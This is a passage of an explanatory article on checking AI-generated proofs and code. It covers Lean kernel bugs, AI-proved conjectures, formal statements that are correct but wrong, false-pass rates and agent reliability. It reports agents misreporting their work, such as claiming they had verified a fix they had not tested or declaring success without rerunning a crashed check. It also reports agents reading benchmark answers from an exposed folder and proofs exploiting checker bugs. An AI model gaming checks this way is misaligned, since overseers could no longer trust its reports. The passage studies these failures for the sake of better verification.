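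A second Lean bug, fixed six days later, did affect comparator. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour.

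Such bugs are rare, but an agent that retries many times, or trains on Lean's verdicts, is more likely to find one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on an older bug in one of Lean's tactics. A second checker with independently written code reduces the risk. One such checker, nanoda, didn't have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but Kumar found a different bug in it and showed that a single proof could exploit both.

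### Open problems proved in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about the difficulty of 3-SAT. In this problem, an algorithm must decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of simple conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(c × n) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of roughly n × log log n / √(log n). Divided by n, this exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c above zero, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(c × n) steps once n is large enough.

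OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper. The proof doesn't cover the paper's exact claim, but it is enough to refute the hypothesis. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture followed in November. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version.

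Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, had not yet understood its proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He says he believes it because Lean certified it and because experts had read and understood the argument. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recounts that two mathematicians attempted a proof in 2019 but withdrew their paper after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, an intermediate result. Lean would not have accepted the main theorem without a valid proof of that lemma.

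Formal checking finds errors in published mathematics too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while translating a famously long proof about finite groups into Lean.

A proof checker can also verify proofs that people struggle to read. The 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6 include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximation. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the proof impossible to read without AI help, although she had worked on the problem for most of her career. The proof nevertheless has a Lean certificate.

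Compared with the weakly checked work in earlier sections, these results suggest that capable models can achieve far more when a strict verifier filters out their mistakes. But the comparison isn't controlled. The mathematical results are a selection of successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 results, some of which solve only special cases. The models were also unreleased and probably stronger than those in most studies of agents. And mathematicians had often already stated the problems precisely, whereas a customer's request or a bug report can be vague.

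Strict checking also can't explain all of the success. Only 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean certificate, and more than 200 lacked one. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. That is a low rate of known failure, but few people could have read much of the material by then. A better test of the effect of strict checking would give one model the same problems twice, once with feedback from Lean and once with feedback only from a model judge, and then formally check all the accepted proofs.

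### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and a proof that it works. The specification, the formal statement of what the program must do, requires that for every input list, each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it.

An agent could submit a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the specification holds for every input, and the kernel is right to accept the proof. Adding conditions one at a time rules out more wrong programs:

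| The output must | A wrong program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Be in order | Returns an empty list | (empty) |
| Also have the same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also contain the same values as the input | Keeps one copy of each value, then fills the gaps with the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
| Be in order and contain each value as often as the input does | None | |

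The missing condition is that the output must contain each value exactly as often as the input does. With this condition, 1, 3, 3 is the only possible output, and the conditions about length and values are unnecessary. The specification still does not limit how long the program can take. A program that tries every possible order would pass, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion possible orders.

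A weak test suite leaves a similar gap, but a proof covers every input, so it can look more conclusive than a few passing tests.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Experts make such mistakes even when they are trying to avoid them. In Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, a team with Lean experience wrote formal statements of the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. Each statement went through a detailed manual review. Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra then searched for remaining problems, and people reviewed what they found:

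- 32 statements had no significant problem.
- 11 contained a mistake by the team.
- 7 matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

After a careful human review, 22% of the statements still contained the team's own errors. The team fixed them before release, and nobody had found any more when the paper was written. This is encouraging for using models as reviewers. They can look for counterexamples and test special cases, which gives them evidence beyond their reading of the text.

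Larger collections have similar problems. Browning and colleagues report that the Formal Conjectures collection had received 511 corrections to its 3,604 statements by October 2026. One statement may need several corrections, so the share of statements that were wrong may be below 14%. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists typical causes, including missing brackets, dropped assumptions and Lean's treatment of numbers. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. This makes the ordinary-looking claim that (a − b) + b = a false when a is 2 and b is 3.

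Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five sets of Lean problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could prove that something was wrong. Half of those cases came from one collection that contained unproved assumptions a solver could cite. The versions overlap, so the counts don't give an error rate.

Mistakes that make a formal statement too strong are easier to notice than those that make it too weak. A statement that is too strong may be impossible to prove, and the attempt may turn up a counterexample. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with proven defects and found that neither of two older models could prove any of them. After the statements were corrected, one model proved three and the other proved two. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove. An AI prover called Aristotle solved one of the mathematician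 Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the trivial proof appeared.

A person can check the formal statement without reading the proof, which often takes far less work than checking both. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page paper showing that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues noted that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

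### Programs with proofs

In verified code generation, a model must write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Early results were poor. *AutoSpec* (2026) lists success rates of 8.69% for Claude 3.7 on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small Lean tasks, and 3.2% for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on VERINA, a similar benchmark. Those models worked through a chat, with ten minutes per task on CLEVER and a single attempt on VERINA.

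Agents that can run Lean and revise their proofs do much better. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, found that they solved nearly all the correct tasks in both benchmarks. The agents also repeatedly found errors in the benchmarks' specifications and programs, and in several cases corrected a task and proved the new version.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, examined CLEVER with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications and report that CLEVER's creators accepted each one. On tasks with a sound starting point, the best agent succeeded from start to finish 96.2% of the time. Agents also wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of the tasks, so they can help specify problems as well as prove solutions. These judgments of error and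 validity are arguable because a vague task description can have several reasonable readings, and a valid proof doesn't show which one the user meant.

These are short programs. *AutoSpec* tested eight coding agents on a newer benchmark and allowed up to 100 tool calls per task. The agents left much of the benchmark unsolved and had particular trouble with programs that work on graphs and matrices.

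### What verification costs in ordinary software

For ordinary software, the work lies in finding proofs and deciding what to prove. Agents are quickly reducing the work of finding proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code, and that the company could do it in 30 hours by November. By contrast, Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing their 50 statements by hand, without proofs, although this included adding missing definitions to Mathlib.

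Formal verification still works only partially on real software. *SpecAgent* (2026) generated specifications strong enough to prove 604 of 811 required properties (74%) in real projects and competition tasks. The 207 unproved properties don't necessarily indicate bugs, since a proof can also fail because the specification or the prover is too weak. Someone still has to investigate them or accept the code without a proof.

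A large system needs many specifications, but people may not have to read them all. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used many Claude Code agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system. They didn't fully trust most of the specifications of individual functions, which the agents could change. If these specifications conflict, Rocq rejects the proof of the theorem about the whole system. People can therefore concentrate on that theorem, although Rocq would not catch an error in it.

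Another way to save effort is to prove something simpler. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reuses fuzz tests, small programs that feed software many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The system turns each test into a theorem that the program never crashes, and an agent proves it. Developers don't have to write a specification, but each theorem covers only one fixed sequence of calls. Lim and colleagues propose theorems about sequences of any length, which are harder to prove. They argue that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than proving it.

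An agent could prove that the shop's function from the first section never crashes, but it could still return the wrong yearly average. To rule that out, a specification would have to define whether customers without orders count towards the average, which the shop has to decide.

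## What a more capable model changes, and what it leaves

More capable models deliver a larger share of correct work, but the errors they still make are harder to catch. False passes therefore fall more slowly than errors do, and sometimes they don't fall at all. There are two opposing views on whether better models will make weak verifiers unimportant, and each is partly right. One is that they will, because a model that is almost always right leaves little for a verifier to miss. The other is that reliability needs work of its own, because a model can solve more tasks and still fail in ways that nobody expects or notices.

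### Failures shift towards checking

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, with two attempts per task. Four were strong models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The fifth was Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 6,000 recorded runs and that solved 33.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 then read each failed run and chose the mistake most responsible from a list of nine.

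Verification mistakes accounted for 47% to 60% of the strong models' failures, the largest share. For the 32B model, they accounted for 27%, while execution mistakes, such as repeating the same step or ignoring an instruction, accounted for 44%. It got stuck repeating itself in 23% of its failed runs, compared with 0% to 7% for the strong models.

These are shares of failed runs, so they don't show that strong models check their work less well. As shares of all runs, the 32B model's figures come to about 18% for verification and 29% for execution. The paper gives a solve rate of 57.8% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6 did about as well, verification mistakes would have ended about 24% of its runs and execution mistakes only 7%. By this rough estimate, the stronger model avoided most execution failures but few or no verification failures. An agent that gets stuck never reaches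 its final check, so a model that gets stuck less often has more chances to get that check wrong.

Strong models also differ in how they fail at checking. In 36% of its failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a check too shallow to reveal the problem, and in 20% its check was wrong or missing. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 10% and 47%. A scaffold that requires a check before the agent finishes might therefore help GPT more than Claude, which usually checks already but needs to test more thoroughly.

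The paper's examples of these labels all come from the 32B model. The example of an incorrect check is a task in which a program had to clean up properly when a user interrupted it from the keyboard. The agent tested a timeout instead, which triggers a different error, and reported that it had verified the interruption. The example of a shallow check is a task whose official tests covered 11 properties of a software package. The agent confirmed four, then reinstalled the package, which could have undone one of them.

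The labels are open to question. None of the nine describes an ordinary bug, so a bug that the agent overlooks will tend to count as a verification mistake. For example, when the 32B model translated a COBOL program into Python, its code overwrote a book's ID number with the book's new owner. The model's comparison script then crashed, and the model declared success without running the script again. The failure counts as stopping too early, although the model had also written the wrong code five times. Strong models mostly make plausible attempts that contain a mistake, and these labels class that kind of failure as a verification failure. Models are also unreliable at this sort of diagnosis, as Bi and colleagues found.

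### Why the remaining errors are harder to catch

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the verifier fixed and change the model whose work it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the correct answers. Strong models fail mainly on hard problems, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers used only problems that every model had sometimes got wrong. For each problem, they compared one wrong answer from each model.

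Weaker models' errors were easier to detect. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with examples. A weak model's solution often contradicts itself, which the judge can notice. A strong model may overlook a case near the beginning and then reason correctly from there, so every later step is consistent with the mistake. The wrong zero in the shop's report, which the agent's own test repeated, is this kind of error.

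Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the effect. When a model makes fewer real mistakes, a larger share of its answers marked wrong are actually right, and a judge that accepts those is correct. The models are also old and were answering questions, not working as agents. But Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. Agents with the strongest models exposed a smaller share of their own wrong first candidates than most other agents did.

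Wrong answers from more capable models are also more likely to pass software tests, which run the code without evaluating the model's reasoning. Iyengar measured how often wrong solutions to the HumanEval exercises passed the original tests. This false-pass rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between solve rate and false-pass rate was 0.97, where 1 means the two orderings are identical. For ten models on the MBPP exercises, it was 0.95.

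For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar traces the effect to the acceptance threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had generally given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether they were right or wrong.

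Resetting the threshold whenever the model changes is a simple remedy for this part of the problem. A test suite has no threshold, so the only way to make it stricter is to write better tests.

### Fewer errors, but as many false passes

An invented case shows how a better model can leave the number of false passes unchanged. Suppose a test suite accepts all correct code, rejects all code with obvious errors and accepts all code with subtle errors. A new model avoids most of the obvious errors but makes as many subtle ones as before:

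| Out of 100 candidates | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 80 |
| Obvious errors (rejected) | 40 | 10 |
| Subtle errors (accepted) | 10 | 10 |
| False-pass rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Pass precision | 83% | 89% |

The false-pass rate rises from 20% to 50%, even though the tests haven't changed. Accepted work becomes more trustworthy, because 10 of every 90 accepted candidates are wrong instead of 10 of every 60, but 100 tasks still produce 10 faulty results. A team that measured the tests on the older model would expect the false-pass rate to stay at 20%, which would mean only 4 faulty results and a pass precision of 95%.

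If p is the solve rate and f is the false-pass rate, false passes make up (1 − p) × f of all candidates. Here p rises enough to cut errors by a factor of 2.5, so false passes decline only if f rises by less than that factor.

A more capable model can produce more false passes. Of Vicuna-7B's wrong solutions, 1.5% passed, so it produced at most 1.5 false passes per 100 attempts. GPT-4o's rate was 31%, so it would stay within that limit only if fewer than about 5 in 100 attempts were wrong. Very weak models produce few false passes because their code usually fails even a poor test. GPT-4o's accepted code could still be more trustworthy, because far more of its solutions were right.

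### A better model as the verifier

A stronger model can also check work, which is the best reason to expect greater capability to solve verification failures. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are usually better at judging solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was close to linear.

Judges largely stopped improving on hard problems. In mathematics, their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason may be that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. If a judge gets a hard problem wrong, it may reject a correct solution.

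The benefit of a stronger judge also shrank as the solver improved. As a judge, GPT-4o had its largest advantage over the small model Qwen2.5-7B when checking weak or middling solvers on problems of medium difficulty. When the solver was Qwen2.5-72B, either judge raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. By contrast, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between two weaker solvers, Gemma 2 9B and 27B, from 10.3 points to 2.5 on fairly easy math problems. Weak models still can't catch up with strong ones by retrying alone, but a judge that catches their errors more easily can bring them closer.

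As models become more capable, solvers' errors get harder to detect, but judges also get better at detecting them. If the same model fills both roles, its leniency towards its own errors makes it less likely to catch them.

### One success in eight runs, or eight in a row

Two measures show why a high solve rate may not be enough. Besides pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, there is pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

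pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For eight runs, this gives:

| Solve rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

An agent with a 90% solve rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all of them. To reach a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a solve rate of 98.7%.

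As with Microsoft's benchmark, pass@k describes what the user gets only if a reliable check can identify the successful run and the failed runs do no harm. Otherwise, pass^k is the better measure.

At an average solve rate of 90%, average pass^8 can't fall below 43%, however much tasks vary in difficulty. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has the same average solve rate, but its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. More attempts won't help it with the tenth task, and if it gives the same wrong answer every time, comparing its runs won't reveal the error either. An agent whose failures are scattered is less dependable on any one task, but its runs give different answers, which can alert someone to a problem.

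### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a single success rate hides differences like these. They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost a similar amount |
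| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

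The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

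Over these 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that, across both benchmarks combined, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% for the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

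Part of this contrast comes from how the scores work. For a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, the outcome-consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on a task therefore scores 0.36 both before and after, and one that improves from 10% to 50% drops from 0.64 to 0. In the tracker, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, and the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Counting consistent failure as reliable makes sense for someone who wants to know what to expect, but most users want consistent success.

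Robustness also had little room to improve, because the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 out of 1. The overall reliability scores span a narrow range, but more accurate agents still tend to be more reliable, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the two columns. The study therefore shows only that its reliability score changes much less than accuracy, not that capability and reliability are unrelated.

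An agent's confidence could help verify its work with little extra compute if it were higher for correct work than for incorrect work. Newer models are better calibrated, which Rabanser and colleagues define as having average confidence close to the average success rate. But an agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated by this definition, even though its reports don't help identify which tasks it got wrong.

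Users need agents with high discrimination, the probability that a successful task gets a higher confidence rating than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.54, and the highest score for any agent is 0.75. On GAIA, discrimination hasn't clearly improved, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. When discrimination is low, a person who checks only the work the agent is unsure about will miss many of its errors.

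### Corrections and newer models

The version of the study that AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* introduced in February 2026 covered 14 models. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton reports that all the new models were noticeably more accurate, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them. A model's results can also differ greatly between the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other.

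The researchers also had to repair their own checks. Their original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task whose five runs didn't all end the same way. Their scaffold had left the GAIA answers in a folder that the agent could open, and agents also looked up answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A weak verifier can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the researchers excluded them from the main results. This made most agents look better calibrated, because a confident correct answer counts as overconfidence when the answer key is wrong.

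The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, one of them very small, and uses only one scaffold for each, although changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. It also uses GPT-4o to judge safety violations.

The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and Microsoft's results on customer and office tasks suggest that some later models are more consistent. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a lower average success rate than GPT-5.4 but solved far more tasks on every attempt. Microsoft also trained Qwen3.8-27B directly for consistency, which supports the view that reliability needs separate work and shows that such work can succeed.

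### Whether high enough accuracy would settle the matter

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that models will become reliable on their own once they are capable enough. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. They add that one agent may always fail on the same tasks, which people can identify and handle separately, while an equally accurate agent fails on different tasks each time.

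Their reply is convincing for current agents, though it also takes a good verifier to identify the tasks an agent always fails. The objection is stronger for any fixed kind of work. If a model's solve rate on routine bug fixes rises from 90% to 99.9%, at most one fix in a thousand can be a false pass, even if the tests accept every fix.

As models improve, users give them longer and harder tasks, and the solve rate drops again. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, a larger share of the accepted work was wrong on the harder benchmarks, mainly because models solved fewer of the tasks.

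Capability also depends on verifiers, so developers who hope the next model will make up for weak checks may need better checks to train it. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 10,000 runs, and then on only the 6,000 that had passed every test. The smaller set produced the better agent, with a solve rate of 33.4% instead of 28.2%. In a separate experiment with 1,000 tasks, they left out the written criteria for reviewing the tests, and the trained model's score fell from 26.7% to 22.8%.
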